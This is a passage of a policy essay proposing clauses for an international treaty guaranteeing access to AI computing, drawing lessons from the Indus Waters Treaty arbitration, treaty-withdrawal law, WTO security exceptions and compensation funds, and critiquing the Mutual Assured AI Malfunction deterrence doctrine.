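A treaty can reduce the danger by limiting what D pays for. D should pay nothing for duties that O and H already have, such as preventing significant harm to the river. D can pay for reserved computing, because customary law does not oblige O to supply it. The United States similarly paid Canada to build and operate water storage that Canada had no duty to provide. D should also settle the price before its hospitals adopt the model, because afterwards D would have no alternative and O could demand almost the full 8.

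No payment should rise during an interruption or within a year after it. Dependent states could also promise one another not to pay more during that period, so that O could not collect a higher fee from each of them in turn. But D may break that promise when its own hospitals are offline. The deposit is more reliable because O has already handed over the money and would lose it under a rule it accepted in advance, without any government having to refuse O's demands.

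### States with little to offer

A poor country may have no spare electricity, no important minerals and a very small market. Its patients could benefit as much as those in a rich country, but its government could not pay as much. Suppose the guarantee is worth 8 to such a state, but the state can pay only 2 and the guarantee still costs O 3. Other parties would have to add at least 1 before O had any reason to agree.

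The Montreal Protocol set a precedent with its fund, through which richer members pay poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. A compute treaty could have a similar fund, financed by a small charge on each rented chip-hour. Richer dependent states would have some interest in contributing, because the controlling state would find it harder to leave a treaty with a hundred parties than one with ten. They might still prefer to spend the money on their own computing, so contributions should be compulsory.

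Poor states can also buy together. D's hospitals and banks alone would pay about $88 million a year in rent. Twenty states of D's size would pay about $1.75 billion, and O's company would not want to lose a customer that large. A joint contract that barred members from accepting separate terms would also stop O from offering one member a discount to abandon the rest.

Even with a fund, the stronger parties may put their own concerns first. The interim agreements on the Columbia River dealt with power and floods but deferred a planned body for ecosystems and Indigenous cultural values. Bankes argues that this deferral makes the agreements disproportionately favour the United States. A compute treaty that began with chip sales and left poor countries' access for a later protocol could produce the same result. O's benefits under the treaty should therefore start only when the capacity reserved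 for those countries is available.

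## Settling disputes and limiting suspension and exit

Even if O receives generous payments under the treaty, a later government in O may decide that a crisis matters more. India stopped applying the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025. Pakistan went to arbitration and won on every main point, but India still doesn't apply the treaty. This is the hardest case for a drafter, because an upstream state that had complied for almost 65 years cited security as its reason for stopping and then refused to recognise the judges.

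### How the Indus treaty works

In April 1948, months after the partition of British India, officials on the Indian side closed canals that irrigated fields in Pakistan and kept them closed for several weeks. The World Bank later mediated, and the two countries signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960. The treaty allocates whole rivers instead of shares of water. *The Suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty*, a note from the American Society of International Law, explains that India received the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej in the east, and Pakistan received the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab in the west. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if they run on the natural flow and store very little water.

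Three bodies deal with disagreements. The Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country, exchanges data and inspects works. If the commissioners cannot settle a technical question, such as the depth of a spillway, either government can ask for a neutral expert, who is an engineer. Legal disputes go to a court of arbitration formed for the case. Both countries took part when a neutral expert ruled on the Baglihar dam in 2007 and when a court ruled on the Kishenganga plant in 2013.

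The system broke down in 2016 because each country chose a different body for the same dispute. Pakistan objected to design features of Kishenganga and Ratle, a planned plant on the Chenab, and asked for a court, while India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank, which has a role in appointing both, paused the two requests for about five years. According to ASIL (2025), Pakistan refused to help choose the expert, who was not in place until October 2022, at almost the same time as the court. India opened Kishenganga in 2018, during the pause.

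India has never appeared before this court. According to The Indian Express, India argues that the treaty does not allow parallel proceedings on the same issues, so the World Bank broke the treaty by setting up the court. The objection has some force, because two bodies could contradict each other about one dam. The court rejected the objection in 2023. It later held that its awards and the expert's decisions are each binding within their own field (Pratap 2026, *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*).

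### The "abeyance" and the award of 31 August 2026

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. In May the two countries fought for four days.

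Pakistan asked the five-member court already considering the dam designs to rule on the treaty's status. Newspapers often attribute this court's rulings to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that only acts as its secretariat. In June 2025 the court held that it could still decide the case despite India's announcement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) reports that the court heard Pakistan's lawyers for three days in April 2026 and that India did not answer the invitation. The court therefore took India's arguments from its letters and public statements.

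The court unanimously rejected all of those arguments on 31 August. "Abeyance" has no established meaning in treaty law, as Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reported, so the court examined whether India could suspend or terminate the treaty. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasons. The treaty's terms keep it in force until both countries change or end it through another treaty. India's sovereignty does not give it a right to leave, because a state must perform the treaties it has accepted.

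India had also accused Pakistan of breaching the treaty first. The court replied that Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate and that its letters showed some willingness to do so. When Pakistan objected to Indian dams, it was using a right the treaty gave it. The court took the allegation of terrorism seriously but held that terrorism, even if proven, would not be a material breach of this treaty, which regulates only the use of the rivers. The alleged terrorism also had not stopped India from building plants on them.

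India's remaining grounds were population growth, energy needs, new dam technology and climate change. The court found that each change was foreseeable in 1960, was not central to the parties' consent, or had not radically altered India's duties. It also found that no armed conflict existed at the time of the award and that a treaty of this type would continue to apply during one.

The court also considered whether the suspension was a lawful countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act by which a state tries to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. *In Abeyance~ II* (De, 2025) had put forward this defence for India, along with necessity and self-defence. The court found that India did not meet the conditions for a countermeasure because the suspension would impair India's human-rights obligations, obstruct a return to normal performance and disable the procedure for settling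 disputes.

### The limits on Ratle and India's reply

On the same day, the court restricted work on the Ratle dam. India may not pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above set levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which the court expects in July 2027. India must also report changes to its construction schedule. Under that schedule, most of the concrete would be in place before the expert ruled, and reinforced concrete is difficult and expensive to remove. The court refused Pakistan's further requests to affirm that India was building at its own risk and to order full compliance while the court considered the treaty's status, as Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported.

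India's foreign ministry replied that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" and that its rulings would not affect Indian projects (The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026)). On 20 November a ministry spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in this position (Republic World's *‘Absolutely No Change’*). Two days later Pakistan's climate minister, who was in Delhi for another meeting, offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him (Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận*). That month, however, the chairman of Pakistan's Senate called any attempt to block or divert Pakistan's water an act of war (Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’* (2026)).

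The expert is probably continuing without India, though reports conflict. The Indian Express wrote that his process stopped after the abeyance, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) announced a revised work programme in January, and the order on Ratle depends on his decision.

Pakistan has lost river data and legal certainty, but it has not yet lost control of its main water supply. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that India is still years away from storing or diverting water on a large scale. Pakistan therefore has time to negotiate, whereas O can cut off D's hospitals from compute in an evening without building anything.

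### Lawful ways to suspend or leave

O's lawyers would look for grounds to leave the treaty in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts treat the convention's main rules on ending treaties as customary international law, so those rules also bind states such as India that have not ratified it.

Under Article 60, a material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with several parties, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If a trader in D resold a few hundred chips to a customer that O has barred, O could call this a material breach by D and suspend the access guarantee.

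The Indus award would protect D less than it appears to. The judges could set terrorism aside because the treaty was only about water. A compute treaty would deal with cyberattacks, smuggling and the misuse of models, so O's security complaints would often be about matters the treaty covers. The treaty should therefore define material breach narrowly, for example as a deliberate violation by a government that continues 60 days after a warning, and let only a tribunal decide whether one has occurred.

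A party may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. Hungary invoked this ground after abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, citing political change, falling profits and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected its claim in 1997. Anyone who signs a compute treaty expects models to improve quickly, so O would struggle to argue that a stronger model was unforeseen. The treaty can remove any remaining doubt by stating that progress in chips or models is a reason to revise the annexes, not to end the treaty.

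Many treaties also contain an express right to withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and announced in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day of notice. Other states never agreed on whether this was valid. A compute treaty should require a party that revives a suspended notice to restart the full notice period.

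Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not necessarily make D safer. The Indus treaty gave India no way to leave alone, and India invented one. Had it been able to give five years' notice, it might have done so and kept performing in the meantime, though nobody can know. O is also more likely to sign a treaty that it can leave. The Energy Charter Treaty offers a useful compromise, because it lets a state withdraw on one year's notice but protects existing investments for another 20 years. Twenty years would be absurdly long for a model, but five would match the life of the chips:

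> *Illustrative clause on withdrawal:* A Party may withdraw by giving two years' written notice. For three further years, it shall continue to perform its duties towards any service registered before the notice. Withdrawal does not end a pending dispute.

### Who judges a security exception

O would hardly need to withdraw if it could invoke a broad security exception. The best-known one is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a World Trade Organization member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as an "emergency in international relations". Members argued for decades about whether "it considers" left the whole decision to the state invoking the exception.

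In April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether panels can review a state's security measures. Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel could not review its measures, and the United States supported that view as a third party. The panel disagreed, holding that panels decide objectively whether an emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. The state defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. Russia met this test and won, because its relations with Ukraine had been in open crisis since 2014.

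If a compute treaty copied Article XXI, O might struggle to use the emergency ground after an alleged model flaw like the one in June 2026. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability, and a software flaw is none of these. But another paragraph requires no emergency and covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. O could try to apply it to chips, and D would then have to litigate whether wording from 1947 covers them.

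The United States has never accepted the 2019 reasoning. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for the exception because there was no sufficiently serious emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. The cases remain there because the United States blocks appointments to the body, which has had no members since 2020. A good definition of security is therefore not enough if O can disable the body that applies it.

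> *Illustrative clause on security:* A Party may depart from this treaty during an armed conflict or when an armed attack is imminent, if this is necessary to protect its essential security interests. The panel shall review whether these conditions are met. The exception does not cover minimum service, incident notices or the settlement of disputes.

This wording omits "it considers". Those words were also missing from the security exception in the treaty that the American embargo breached in the *Nicaragua* case, and the International Court of Justice relied on their absence when it reviewed that exception. States don't need the exception to respond to danger from a model, since the emergency procedure already covers it.

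If O insists on being the only judge of its security, D could accept that on condition that O pays when it invokes the exception. O would not have to prove anything, but D would receive the deposit for every day without service. O could still act freely in a real crisis and would have a reason not to declare false ones.

### Years for a ruling, weeks for a cut-off

The Indus procedures would be far too slow to help D.

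| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Neutral expert on Ratle, from India's request to the expected decision | Almost 11 years |
| Award on the abeyance, from India's announcement | 16 months |
| Interim order on Ratle, from Pakistan's request | At least 5 months |
| Cut-off of June 2026, from start to finish | 18 days |

After 11 years, the campus would have replaced its chips twice, and the model in dispute would be long obsolete. Roughly half of that delay came from the argument over who should decide the case. The expert's work alone will have taken nearly five years.

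International judges can work faster when the question is narrow. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the country whose flag a ship flies can in certain cases ask for the ship's prompt release from detention in exchange for a financial guarantee. In November 1997 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied for the release of the tanker *Saiga*, which Guinea had seized. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose judges were already in office, ordered the release 21 days later in exchange for a guarantee of $400,000 plus the value of the cargo. It left the legality of the seizure for a later case. Guinea did not release the ship until the end of February 1998, almost three months after the order.

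### Remedies that act within days

The commission's technical panel can follow this example, because it is in place before a dispute begins. Its 10-day limit for reviewing emergencies should apply to other technical disputes too:

> *Illustrative clause on rapid rulings:* The panel shall rule on any technical dispute about a registered service within 10 days, even if a Party does not take part. The ruling is binding until a tribunal replaces it. The service shall continue at its registered level while the dispute lasts, except during an emergency interruption.

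Suppose O gives the usual 60 days' notice that it will withdraw the banks' model. D applies to the panel on the first day and has its answer with 50 days left. If the panel orders the service to continue, a tribunal can take six months over the legal questions while the banks stay online. O will object that the panel may err and force the company to serve D for months against O's will. But the service was lawful until the notice, so continuing it changes less than stopping it would.

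The treaty should also prevent the parties from choosing different forums, as India and Pakistan did. Technical questions should go to the panel first and legal ones to a single tribunal, whose members the parties appoint before the campus opens. If O disputes the tribunal's jurisdiction, the tribunal should decide the issue while the panel keeps working. None of this forces O to obey, so D also needs remedies that work without O's help.

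A deposit is one of them. If O had to pay D twice the daily rent of its chips, to cover extra radiologists and manual fraud checks, a deposit of one year's rent, about $88 million, would last six months. The deposit must be in a bank that O cannot order to freeze it. In 1981 Iran and the United States agreed to place $1 billion of Iranian assets in an account in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal could pay successful American claimants. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The claimants received their money even though the two governments had no diplomatic relations, but Iran stopped keeping the balance at that level in the 1990s. O should therefore pay the full deposit at the start.

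Money would not get scans read on the evening of a cut-off, so D also needs reserve capacity outside the campus. The 2,000 H100-equivalents needed for minimum service would cost about $62.5 million. D could keep them on its own territory with an older version of the hospitals' model. A trustee in a fourth country could hold the key to the model and release it if the panel found a cut-off unjustified. O would have to license the chips and the model in advance, and would probably agree only to a narrow model that reads scans. The hospitals' twice-yearly drills should include a day running on the reserve.

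Customary law lets D answer a breach with countermeasures, but they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. In the Danube case the Court held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it answered Hungary's breach by diverting most of the river. An agreed scale would spare D that argument. D's payments already stop on the first day of any interruption, but the steps below begin only when the panel finds it unjustified:

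| Time since the finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Same day | The bank starts daily payments to D from the deposit |
| 14 days | H and D stop releasing power for new halls |
| 30 days | D may suspend its promises on chip resale |
| 60 days | Other dependent states exclude O's companies from new public contracts |

The responses should start automatically and end when the service returns. D would hesitate to use the third response, since resold chips could reach dangerous customers and harm countries that have done nothing wrong. Incident warnings should continue throughout. India, for example, stopped sharing data through the Indus Commission but still warned Pakistan of floods through its diplomats in August 2025.

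### A fund for people who suffer harm

The deposit covers a deliberate cut-off, but it does not help a bank in D that loses money because an unknown attacker used a model, possibly on a cluster in another country. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens to victims afterwards. Tran looks to fields such as nuclear energy and vaccines for approaches to adopt, including strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and funds that pool the risk.

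Tran borrows a scheme that classifies risks by their complexity and the time available to respond. Private insurance works best where the victims are easy to identify and the loss is easy to measure, as with a theft from one bank in D. Insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors. After a nuclear accident, governments often have to cover losses above the insurers' limit. An attack that disabled payments across several countries would be even harder to deal with, because it would spread quickly and each government would be tempted to protect its own banks first.

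A compute treaty could combine these methods in layers. The company's insurance would pay first, then an international fund, and finally the upstream states. The nuclear field has a similar arrangement in the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, under which the country with the reactor provides the first layer and all parties contribute to the second, mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Suppose operators paid $30 a year for each registered H100-equivalent, and the world had 100 registered sites with an average of 100,000 each:

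100 × 100,000 × $30 = $300 million a year

The campus would pay $21 million of this. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, so the fund could cover three such thefts a year. It could not cover an attack like NotPetya, the malicious program that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. The treaty would need a ceiling on payouts for each incident and a rule for dividing the money when claims exceed it.

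Victims should have to prove their loss and show that the attacker probably used an advanced model, but they should not have to show which cluster ran it. This would remove the worst problem of proof that D faces under customary law. It would also make careful companies pay for careless ones. The fund should therefore recover its payments from the responsible company or state whenever investigators identify it, and raise the levy for operators with repeated incidents.

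Tran asks what would justify spending public money to underwrite a private technology. A levy on operators mostly avoids this problem, though the fund's last layer does not. Her paper proposes no specific institution because she sees rivalry over AI as a serious obstacle to any binding scheme. A fund among a few friendly states is more realistic than a global one, but it would start with less money and fewer operators to share the risk.

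### If O refuses everything

Suppose O ignores the panel, rejects the tribunal and keeps the model offline. No international police force can make it comply, just as nobody has made India apply the Indus treaty. D still has the deposit, the reserve chips and the support of states that accept the panel's finding. These may change O's mind if it values future cooperation enough. If O still refuses, they give D perhaps six months to move its hospitals and banks to another supplier.

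*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that the great powers will rely on threats instead of judges. The paper assumes that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could overpower all the others, so rivals would have a strong reason to stop it beforehand. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply with malicious software or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Because every power knows this, none should dare to seek sole control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the strategic situation.

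Unlike a treaty, this doctrine doesn't require other states to agree. Large clusters are also easier to sabotage because they are few, visible and dependent on cooling and electricity. Critics have answered that the nuclear comparison is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this doctrine a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about what its rival would achieve. That guess could easily be wrong, since satellites can show buildings but not better algorithms. The rival could also keep copies of its weights elsewhere and resume training, or treat the sabotage as the start of a war.

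Defenders of the threat of sabotage point out that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines and imperfect intelligence. But a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous training run, and inspectors cannot yet rule out a secret run even on a campus they can visit. The threat might make the most powerful states more cautious, but it is too unreliable to replace verification. It could also make verification harder, because governments that fear sabotage may hide their clusters or spread them out.

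The threat is useless to D because it is meant as a response to an attempt at dominance, not to the loss of a scan-reading service. D probably lacks the means to sabotage O's clusters, and attacking the campus in H would damage a neighbour, strain the shared grid and shut down D's own hospitals. International law also forbids countermeasures that involve force.

D is more likely to be a victim of such a strategy, since one of O's rivals might attack the campus because of a model O is training there. D should therefore ask all parties to promise not to attack registered halls that serve hospitals and other essential users. O's rivals might refuse to protect the whole campus, since the doctrine depends on clusters remaining vulnerable. They would have less reason to refuse protection for a separate hall whose connections are too slow for large-scale training. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988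 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every 1 January. They still did so in 2026, eight months after India placed the Indus treaty in abeyance.
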